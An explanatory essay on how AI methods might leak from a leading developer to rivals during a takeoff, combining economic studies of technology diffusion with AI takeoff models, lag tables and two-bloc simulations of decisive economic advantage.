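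Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory with data on the research spending of 1,719 business units in 318 American firms and a survey of research managers. They expected outside knowledge to encourage more research when it was harder to learn. Basic science is usually less tailored to a firm's needs than applied science, and so harder to learn from, and spending rose more with the relevance of basic science. Computer science was an exception among applied fields, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggested that it was advancing so quickly that firms needed to do more research just to keep up.

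In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where ideas leaked more easily, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research. All this evidence is indirect, because it measures firms' research spending rather than their success at copying. Still, it makes a constant diffusion rate look doubtful for a takeoff. Cohen and Levinthal argued that the faster a field generates knowledge, the more staff a firm needs to keep up. If so, a follower with a fixed staff would see its diffusion rate fall as the leader accelerated, and an 11-fold gap would be an underestimate.

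### From schooling to chips

For an AI developer, skilled researchers are the nearest equivalent of schooling, because they can tell which of many published results are worth trying and fill in details that a leaked document omits. Skilled people may be especially valuable to a follower that is far behind. *Catch me if you learn* (Cerina and Manca) used data on 85 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that, among sufficiently poor countries, skilled workers added more to growth the further a country was from the technological frontier. This pattern reversed only among countries close to the frontier.

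Chips also affect how much a follower can absorb, because a developer needs them to test whether a borrowed idea works on its own models. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that a country that catches up in productivity won't necessarily catch up in income, because it also needs to attract physical capital. Sytsma similarly tracks the AI hardware gap separately from the technology gap. In the logistic form, a chip shortage would lower the ceiling, c.

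A shortage of chips may make some of the leader's ideas useless to the follower. Benhabib and Spiegel cite Basu and Weil, who argued that a leader's technology may not suit a country with a very different mix of labour and capital. In AI, a training method that works only on an enormous cluster of chips would be of little use to a developer with a small one. A shortage could also make some of the leader's ideas more useful to the follower, since methods that save compute matter more when chips are scarce.

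Benhabib and Spiegel also allowed for barriers to innovation, such as a country's institutions, that could slow copying however well educated its people are. In AI, the leader's security measures and government restrictions on chip exports would be such barriers. Developers and governments can tighten both during a takeoff, so a forecaster who expects this should let the diffusion rate fall over time.

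Automated researchers have no real counterpart in the models of countries. A population takes decades to become better educated, and copying a new machine doesn't educate a country's population. But when a follower copies an AI that can do research, it immediately has more researchers to copy the next advance. Its diffusion rate can therefore rise with its own capability, which might let it avoid the permanent ceiling of the logistic form.

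How much this helps depends on timing and chips. In the example, the follower needs a tenfold increase in its ability to copy as soon as the leader accelerates, but it gets automated researchers only after it has copied or built them. Those researchers will also be weaker than the leader's at first, and they must run on chips that the follower could otherwise use for training and experiments. A developer with plenty of chips might compensate by running more copies of its weaker researchers, but a developer with few chips would have to choose between absorbing the leader's ideas and training models that use them.

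## How fast technology has spread between countries

Forecasters have to choose the lag or diffusion rate they put into the growth equations. Sytsma writes that people who expect early AI leads to erode are mainly uncertain about how fast this will happen. Economists have estimated how fast ships, telephones and many other inventions spread over two centuries, and some AI forecasters have used their results.

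### Decades from invention to adoption

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, mobile phones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They inferred each adoption date from the shape of a country's usage curve. In their model, use of a technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the inferred dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The adoption lags are measured from a technology's invention, so they are longer than the lags behind a leading country. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, Argentina's lag is 80 years, although it adopted the technology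 only 55 years after the United States.

The average adoption lag in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft was 47 years, but lags varied widely. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18%. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. A forecaster's estimate of how fast AI will spread will therefore depend heavily on which technology they think it resembles.

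Lags have also shortened, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend is hard to extrapolate to AI, because countries adopted the internet after only about six years on average. If the trend continued, the lag would reach zero for a technology invented 14 years after the internet. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend can't continue forever.

Their method assumes that a country's lag for a given technology stays constant, because the data contain too little variation to detect a change. This limitation matters more for takeoff, because the estimates can't show whether a follower's lag shortens or lengthens when the leader speeds up.

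Similar data can give a diffusion rate instead of a lag. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Gan assumes that an AI follower copies about 10.6% of the gap each month, which is roughly thirty times as fast as the 4% average. At the historical rate, copying would close only about 4% of the gap during a one-year takeoff, so a forecaster using that rate would in effect assume that nothing leaks.

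### Having a technology and using it widely

A country can have telephones for decades without having many of them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore estimates both the adoption lag, which shifts a country's usage curve for a technology sideways, and the intensity of use, which shifts it up or down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper that adds newer digital and energy technologies, has similar averages of 41 years and 53%.

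Over two centuries, the lag before poor countries adopted new technologies moved closer to the lag in rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used those technologies widened. The average income of Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity into a growth model, the changes in both reproduced about three-quarters of this increase. Lags explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity explained much of it in the twentieth.

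Takeoff models need an estimate of how soon a few expert rivals learn a method and can make it work, which neither quantity measures directly. Engineers may understand a technology long before their country can afford it. Shipping tonnage and telephone lines depend on incomes, prices and infrastructure as well as knowledge, so adoption lags probably overstate how long knowledge takes to spread.

Still, the difference between arrival and intensity has a parallel in AI. A follower short of chips might learn every new method within weeks but run far fewer automated researchers than the leader. Its lag in methods could shrink while its capability gap grew, much as poor countries got new technologies sooner but fell further behind in using them. The parallel is imperfect because many of the obstacles to use in poor countries, such as a lack of roads or credit, don't affect a large AI developer.

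### What one country's research is worth to another

Studies of research spending come closer to measuring the spread of ideas. *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1993) compared productivity in 22 countries with each country's own accumulated research spending and that of its trade partners, giving more weight to partners from which the country imported more. It estimated that trade partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies, and that foreign research mattered most to the smaller countries. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2009) confirmed the main results and found that the size of the spillovers also depends on a country's institutions.

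A forecaster can't convert that one-quarter share into a diffusion rate, because it describes how countries shared the benefits, not how long they took to arrive. A country can also gain from importing a better machine without learning how to build one.

*Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2002) found that technology spillovers halved with about every 1,200 kilometres of distance in data from 1970 to 1995, although Keller's 2000 working paper found that the effect of distance fell by 20% over the period. Distance seems to matter mainly because it reduces contact. *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier* (Keller, 2001) found that trade patterns explain most of the differences in how much technology passes between pairs of countries. Foreign investment and language skills explain about 15% each, and together the three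 account for almost all of the effect of distance.

Eaton and Kortum (1999), in *International Technology Diffusion*, used patents to trace how ideas spread between countries. Patenting an invention abroad costs money, so inventors tend to do it where they expect protection to be worth the price. Eaton and Kortum inferred from these decisions how many ideas spread to each country. In their model, all countries eventually grow at the same rate, but those that adopt ideas faster are more productive.

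Their earlier working paper, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), attributed about half of American productivity growth to foreign technology. Even a leading country may therefore get much of its progress from others. This is relevant to Kokotajlo's point that a leader that relies on public research finds it hard to keep its lead, measured in time. It also suggests that an AI leader that kept its ideas secret might lose useful ideas from rivals if they did the same.

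### A ten-year delay after AI

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses Comin and Mestieri's lags to estimate what developing countries would lose if AI-driven growth reached them late. In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and developing countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay would leave their incomes at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been, because missing an extra 16 percentage points of growth for ten years multiplies the income gap by e^1.6, or 4.95. A five-year delay would multiply it by 2.2.

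Latham-Proença chose ten years by comparing fast and slow adopters of recent technologies. Slow adopters lagged by about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for mobile phones. He then added a few years because poorer countries use technologies less intensively once they have them.

In his model, a fixed lag might also arise because firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, firms in the poor country have to wait for costs to fall tenfold, which takes about ten years if costs halve every three. If costs fell twice as fast, the lag and the takeoff would both be half as long. Latham-Proença therefore thinks it somewhat inconsistent to combine a very fast takeoff with a long lag. This reasoning applies only to delays caused by cost, since cheaper machines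 wouldn't necessarily help a rival discover a secret training method.

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, the blog post accompanying the model, reproduces a comment by the economic researcher Rasmus Andersen, who objected to the fixed lag itself. Andersen argued that, historically, many followers never completed the transition. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença accepted that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually gets the full boost.

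### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, considers how an AI leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Davidson supposes that once AI and robots can do human work, an economy can invest its output in making more of these workers, so its growth keeps accelerating. In his simplest equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

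A footnote to the essay shows how accelerating growth can turn a constant lead in time into a much larger gap in output. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but output doubles seven times in those 14 years, so its economy is 128 times as large as the other.

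This calculation leaves out trade and the copying of technology. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would grow as one large economy, so Davidson thinks the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. He thinks AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

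The objection that worries Davidson most is that followers can copy the leader. They can take apart a robot, distil the leader's models or learn from a product announcement. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model.

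Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread technology, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American AI might teach a German manufacturer to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies together extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is least certain about how quickly technology would spread and how hard it would be to stop.

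Kokotajlo, citing his 2019 argument, replied in the online discussion of the essay that the leader would hardly need to make this effort. He argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader progressed 100 times as fast as normal, rivals would still need months or years to reproduce a product, and it would be obsolete by then. Like Bostrom, he expected fewer leaks once AIs rather than employees held the important secrets.

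Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. He and Kokotajlo then realised that Davidson had been imagining a follower with powerful AI of its own, while Kokotajlo had been imagining one with only human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost 100 times as fast if the follower's AI were about as good as the leader's, but he didn't expect rivals to have such AI in time.

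Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on how good an AI the follower can use. He estimated that in a takeoff like the one in AI 2027, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute. He accepted that Germany might well fail to catch up using Chinese AI that far behind. It would have a better chance if competing American companies sold it their best models, or if AI progress slowed years before the industrial expansion ended. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already control more than half of the economically useful resources by then.

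The supply of chips could also reverse the result. Kokotajlo began to argue that Israel could win with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, but he dropped that version of the example because the United States, with more than ten times as much compute, would probably catch up quickly.

Outgrowing the rest of the world might not be enough to dominate it either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but their nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating them. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. Another reply was that a large enough technological lead might eventually let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

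### What an AI forecaster can borrow

The historical evidence is a better guide to what affects the spread of AI methods than to how fast they spread. Keller's results suggest that rivals learn more from one another when they have more contact, so closing access to models or restricting trade should slow copying. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that followers can get a technology sooner and still fall further behind in using it.

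Historical studies also support more than one form of equation. Comin and Hobijn's growth model has a fixed lag, as does one of Nelson and Phelps's models, while Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured gradual convergence in similar data. A forecaster should probably try both forms.

These historical speeds are a poor guide to AI. San Francisco is about 9,500 kilometres from Beijing, so if Keller's estimate applied to AI, less than 1% of the benefit of research in one city would reach the other. DeepSeek's use of American techniques makes that hard to believe. Historical adoption lags are also often decades, while estimates of the gaps between AI developers range from months to a couple of years.

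AI methods are easier to spread than steamships were. A follower can copy code or a training recipe without waiting for a factory to build anything, and only a few developers, all with expert staff, need to learn it. These developers also have a very strong motive to keep up. Latham-Proença points out that strong incentives speed up adoption only when a lack of incentive was causing the delay. Such incentives may do little for a developer that can't get enough chips or electricity.

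Secrecy could make AI methods spread more slowly than historical technologies did. Companies that made telephones and computers wanted to sell them, so other firms could buy one and take it apart. An AI developer can keep its best models for its own research and reveal almost nothing about how it built them. Economists' estimates of how fast technology spreads also come from major technologies that eventually spread widely, so the estimates are a poor guide to methods that a developer successfully hides.

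A follower with few chips might also reject a good method that works only at a large scale, because it tested the method on small models and saw no benefit.

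## Takeoff simulations that follow only the leader

Most quantitative models of takeoff simulate one research effort, which improves AI and speeds up as the AI gets better at research. They use neither a lag nor a diffusion rate, so anyone who wants to predict a lead from the results has to add the rivals.

### The research equation

The models share an idea from growth economics, which is that research improves software but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers a stripped-down version, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its assumptions combine into one equation:

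dS/dt = k × (L/(1 − f))^a × C^b × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The constants a and b set how much extra labour and compute help, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k sets the overall speed.

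The term 1 − f represents automation. If AI does 80% of the tasks in almost no time, people can spend all their time on the remaining 20% and do five times as much research. As software improves, f rises along an S-shaped curve, so better software speeds up the research that improves it.

METR wrote this as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's own model, which has more parts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates two skills that AI needs in order to take over research. One is coding, which lets a developer run experiments faster. The other is "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the same notation, the description translates roughly into:

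dS/dt = k × T × X × S^(1 − β)

Here T is research taste and X is how fast the developer completes experiments, which depends on its coding labour (human and AI) and its compute. Effective compute is S times training compute, and more of it produces AIs with better coding ability and research taste.

The two models differ on whether automation is ever complete. In METR's version, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the coding curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all the coding. After that, better coding helps less and less, because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs in this model usually require research taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

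Neither equation has a term for ideas from another developer. A modeller could add one, F(S* − S), where S* is the other developer's software efficiency and F is a diffusion rate, as in Nelson and Phelps's share-of-gap model. The modeller would then also need an equation for the other developer, with that developer's own staff and chips.

### Whose research the equation counts

A single equation implies either fully shared research or no sharing at all, depending on whose researchers L includes. If L covers everyone who works on AI, all their discoveries go into the same S and everyone can build on them immediately. If L covers only one company's staff, the company and outsiders learn nothing from each other.

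The older models come closer to representing shared research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 divided research on both AI software and AI hardware into many tasks, according to the AI Futures Project. Most AI developers buy chips that other companies design, so research covering both makes more sense as the work of a whole industry than of one company. Davidson estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of these tasks to doing all of them. With his settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, in 2040. Newer data on compute and algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

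Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the economy, with equations for output, consumption, investment, and how much compute goes to training AI rather than running it. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034. Its documentation lists three main add-ons, for investors' uncertainty, workers' moves between jobs, and positive externalities in R&D. These externalities are benefits of research that go to someone who didn't pay for it, so they're related to leakage. They can affect how much research investors will fund, which was Barro and Sala-i-Martin's concern about copying. But none of these add-ons splits the frontier into a leader and a follower.

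Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find can also contain an assumption about sharing. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, uses a parameter, r, that determines whether progress accelerates once AI has automated research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, until software approaches its limits.

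*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) compares the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field and find that software has probably improved faster than this number has grown, which makes an accelerating takeoff plausible. Counting the whole field makes sense when researchers publish, because each company's progress then depends on many people it doesn't employ.

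The same r may not apply to a secretive company. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers in the field doubles every two years, and one company's staff doubles every year. Calculated from the number of researchers in the field, r is 2, well above the threshold of 1 beyond which progress accelerates. If the company achieved the same progress using only its own ideas, its r would be exactly 1. A forecaster who applies the field's r to one company should therefore explain why the company would get the same returns from its research alone.

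### One project in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027 combines the two ways of counting. It estimates how long human-only research would take "humanity", then shortens that time by a multiplier that applies to "the leading AGI project". This may be only loose wording, but taken literally, it means that either the leader does all of humanity's AI research or everyone else speeds up equally and keeps sharing ideas.

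Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier only on factors inside a single project, by estimating how much a superhuman coder would improve its experiments. The project could concentrate its compute on the most urgent work, run smaller experiments, waste fewer of them and test more variables at once. It would lose a little because its AI coders would all share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined these guesses into a speedup of 5.8 and rounded it down to 5.

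To see how much outside ideas could matter, suppose four equally productive developers share everything and never duplicate one another's work. One gets a superhuman coder and does its own research five times as fast, while the others continue at their old speed. If all four stop sharing, the leader has only its own research, which used to be a quarter of the total and is now five times as fast, so it progresses only 1.25 times as fast as before. If it hides its own work but still learns from the others, it progresses twice as fast as before. It progresses five times as fast only if the others get superhuman coders too and everyone keeps sharing.

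Real developers repeat much of each other's work, so a leader that cut itself off would lose less than this. The loss also matters less as automation advances. At a multiplier of 250, a leader without any outside ideas would still progress more than 60 times as fast as the four developers did together. If every developer kept its ideas secret, this could therefore delay the early part of takeoff considerably without preventing the later part. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the first step after the superhuman coder is about four months. With only a quarter of humanity's research effort, the leader would take about sixteen months.

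The AI Futures Model also simulates one "AGI project" with its own coding staff and compute. Outside ideas enter indirectly, through the data. The model starts from the recent growth of effective compute, which leading companies achieved while reading published research and hiring from one another. It attributes that progress to the project's own inputs, so when automation speeds up those inputs, the outsiders' contribution in effect speeds up too.

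When the AI Futures Project released this model in December 2025, it predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, while the previous model had predicted 2027 or 2028. The date moved later mainly because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, largely because coding agents were improving faster than expected.

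*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an August change to the takeoff model, which now simulates the training run of the leading AI model. Earlier versions let the simulated project benefit from new algorithms without first training a model with them. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A rival that copied a new algorithm would face the same training delay.

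The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarifies that the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that's right, the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. However, METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company's rivals have accelerated as much.

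### From milestone dates to a lead

People can use a forecast about the leader to forecast its gap with rivals by assuming that each rival follows the same path some months later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates this lag. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

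The table applies lags of 1, 3, 6 and 9 months to the median dates in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. They call an AI that matches the best human researcher a superhuman AI researcher, and they call the next milestone a superintelligent AI researcher. Each cell shows the follower's position on the day the leader reaches a given milestone.

| Leader reaches | 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
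|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (March 2027) | 1 month before superhuman coder | 3 months before superhuman coder | 6 months before superhuman coder | 9 months before superhuman coder |
| Superhuman AI researcher (July 2027) | 3 months after superhuman coder | 1 month after superhuman coder | 2 months before superhuman coder | 5 months before superhuman coder |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027) | 3 months after superhuman AI researcher | 1 month after superhuman AI researcher | 2 months after superhuman coder | 1 month before superhuman coder |
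| Superintelligence (April 2028) | 4 months after superintelligent AI researcher | 2 months after superintelligent AI researcher | 3 months after superhuman AI researcher | Just reaching superhuman AI researcher |

A follower up to three months behind never falls a full milestone behind the leader. A follower nine months behind has only just automated AI research when the leader reaches superintelligence. Its multiplier is then 25, compared with the leader's 2,000, and by the forecast's estimates its remaining research would take humans alone 114 years. If a decisive strategic advantage requires a gap that large, a nine-month lead could provide one but a one-month lead might not, even though the forecast for the leader is the same in both cases.

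The forecast itself doesn't imply any of these lags. Whoever makes such a table brings in the fixed lag from outside.

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates suggests that a follower with few chips couldn't keep to the leader's timetable. They guess that researchers at a leading company would progress at 40% of their normal speed if they had a tenth of the compute. They started from informal polls, including one in which six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60%, and lowered the figure because frontier research needs more compute. At 40% speed, a follower would take about 32 months to repeat the leader's 13-month takeoff. If it started six months behind, it would finish about 25 months behind. Leakage would have to make up for the whole difference in speed to keep the lag at six months. This calculation is crude because the follower would also have fewer chips to run its AI researchers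 on, and the 40% figure comes from questions about human researchers.

The choice of dates also changes the results. The median dates in the table don't describe a single simulated takeoff. They span thirteen months, while the forecast's median lengths for each step add up to only about nine, because a few simulations in which a step takes decades affect the total more than they affect the typical step. Takeoff in the AI 2027 story also lasts nine months, from March to December 2027. On the story's dates, a follower nine months behind would just be getting its first superhuman coder when the leader reached superintelligence, and one six months behind would still lack a superhuman AI researcher.

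Uncertainty about the speed of takeoff makes a bigger difference. At the fast end of the forecast's 80% interval, the leader reaches superintelligence in June 2027, when a follower six months behind is still three months away from a superhuman coder. At the slow end, takeoff lasts more than 70 years and a six-month lag would hardly matter. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year after coding is fully automated, and a 60% chance within three years. A forecast of the lead needs to combine these chances with a range of lags, because a table based on medians makes the result look much more certain than it is.

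### What a six-week delay does to a lead

Takeoff models that follow only the leader can also estimate the effect of slowing down. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial, given how close the competing companies are.

The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that delaying pretraining would do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate assumes that the company continues research and development while pretraining waits. The company recovers most of the lost time by using the better methods it finds during the delay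 once the training run begins.

Whether a delay at one company also delays dangerous capabilities worldwide depends on its rivals. If Anthropic leads and its rivals keep working, these capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later only if every rival is at least that far behind. If Anthropic isn't the leader, its delay might not postpone them at all, unless the leader relies on ideas from Anthropic. The risk to Anthropic's own position depends on how far the delay sets it back. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if a six-week delay set it back six weeks, but only about 3% if the delay set it back three days.

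Leakage matters more for longer delays. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Lifland generously assumes here that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

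Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the models still waiting.

Suppose American developers adopt the 60-day wait and the leading Chinese developer, six months behind, doesn't. If China's calendar lag is fixed, the wait also delays China by 126 days and the American lead stays at six months. If nothing leaks, China isn't delayed, so the lead shrinks to less than two months. If China makes some progress of its own and copies a share of the gap, the lead would probably end up somewhere in between. The simulation of the leader is the same in all three cases, but the share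 of the lead lost by waiting ranges from zero to more than two-thirds.

The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to delay China somewhat too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. This suggests that a country can slow down without losing its whole lead, but the size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American ideas. Lifland still sees a need for an agreement with China, because he thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

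The project may have begun to model rivals directly. Lifland illustrates the waiting period with a link to the project's online policy tool, and the link's settings list a "Leading lab" in the United States, followed by what appears to be a Chinese developer.

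## A two-bloc economic model in which leads grow or fade

Unlike most takeoff simulations, Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* includes a rival. Its equations describe the gaps between two "blocs", which can be countries or alliances. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps reinforcing itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. This definition concerns income and productivity, and a bloc could meet it without dominating anyone.

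This model represents leakage mainly through a single number rather than a separate equation. That number also covers AI's ability to improve itself, and most of the results depend on whether it is positive or negative.

### Three gaps

Sytsma tracks how much better the leader's technology is, how much more widely its economy uses AI, and how much more hardware it has to run AI on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. In slightly simpler notation than Sytsma's, the equations are:

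dx/dt = φ + ax + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + ch

Here x is the technology gap, z the deployment gap, h the hardware gap and y the income gap. The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that later fades.

The technology equation adds three influences on the leader's lead. The first, φ, widens the lead at a steady rate while the head start lasts. The last, β × min(z, h), represents learning from use, since a bloc that runs AI more widely gets more data and experience to improve it. Hardware limits this learning because a bloc can't learn from systems it doesn't have the chips to run.

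The middle term, ax, makes the change in the lead depend on how large the lead already is. If ideas leak to the follower faster than AI helps the leader pull ahead, a is negative and the lead tends to shrink. If AI's contribution to its own improvement outweighs the leakage, a is positive and the lead tends to grow.

Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, the head start is over, and neither bloc learns from deployment. If a is −0.14 a year, the gap halves about every five years. Because the gap is a logarithm, the leader is 1.4 times as good after five years and 1.2 times after ten. If a is +0.14, the gap doubles about every five years, so the leader is 4 times as good after five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after fifteen.

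When a is negative, the technology equation is the log-linear form of copying from the growth literature, in which the follower closes a fixed share of a gap measured in doublings. Allowing a to be positive lets the gap grow, which those models of countries didn't do. But a combines the effects of AI self-improvement and leakage, so its value can't separate them. A leader whose AI strongly improves itself but who leaks many ideas can have the same a as one whose AI barely improves itself and who leaks none.

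### How a lead can grow while ideas leak

The leader can pull away even if a is negative, because better technology encourages deployment (through ρ) and deployment improves technology (through β). Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. With plenty of hardware, it makes the lead grow if:

βρ > ab

Both a and b are negative here, so their product, ab, is positive. It represents the combined strength of the forces that erode leads in technology and deployment. If a is −0.14, b is −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.2, then βρ is 0.04 and ab is 0.028, so the lead grows, though it takes more than 20 years to double. If ideas leaked about twice as fast, with a at −0.30, ab would be 0.06 and the lead would fade.

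When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more of it. The condition becomes:

βμ > a(c + μ)

The parameter μ is the rate at which an income gap turns into a hardware gap, and c is the rate at which a hardware lead erodes. If β is 0.5, μ is 0.05 and c is −0.2, a technology lead grows when a is −0.14 but fades when a is −0.30. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a rich leader, although it also slows the leader down.

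### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so Sytsma drew each one uniformly at random from a wide range. The range for a was −0.30 to 0.50 per year. The ranges for β and ρ were both 0 to 1, because no historical evidence exists for either. The range for μ was 0.003 to 0.1, meant to cover everything from today's spending on cloud computing to a wartime mobilisation that takes a tenth of national output.

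The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment either responded to productivity almost at once ("fast capital") or built up gradually from savings ("slow capital"). Sytsma writes in a blog post on the results that there were 4,000 runs, or 500 for each of the eight combinations. Each run covered 20 years.

The blocs converged in about 20% of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the other runs the lead reinforced itself but didn't always become large, so Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the blocs started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

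| Head start | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start and faster investment both make an extreme gap more likely. With 500 runs in each cell, random variation could move a figure by about four percentage points, so the small difference between the 6- and 12-month head starts under slow capital could be due to chance.

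Four-fifths of the runs diverged, but many of these did not lead to dominance because the lead grew too slowly to matter much within 20 years. The diverging runs that did not reach a 100-fold gap ended with the leader only about 30% richer on average.

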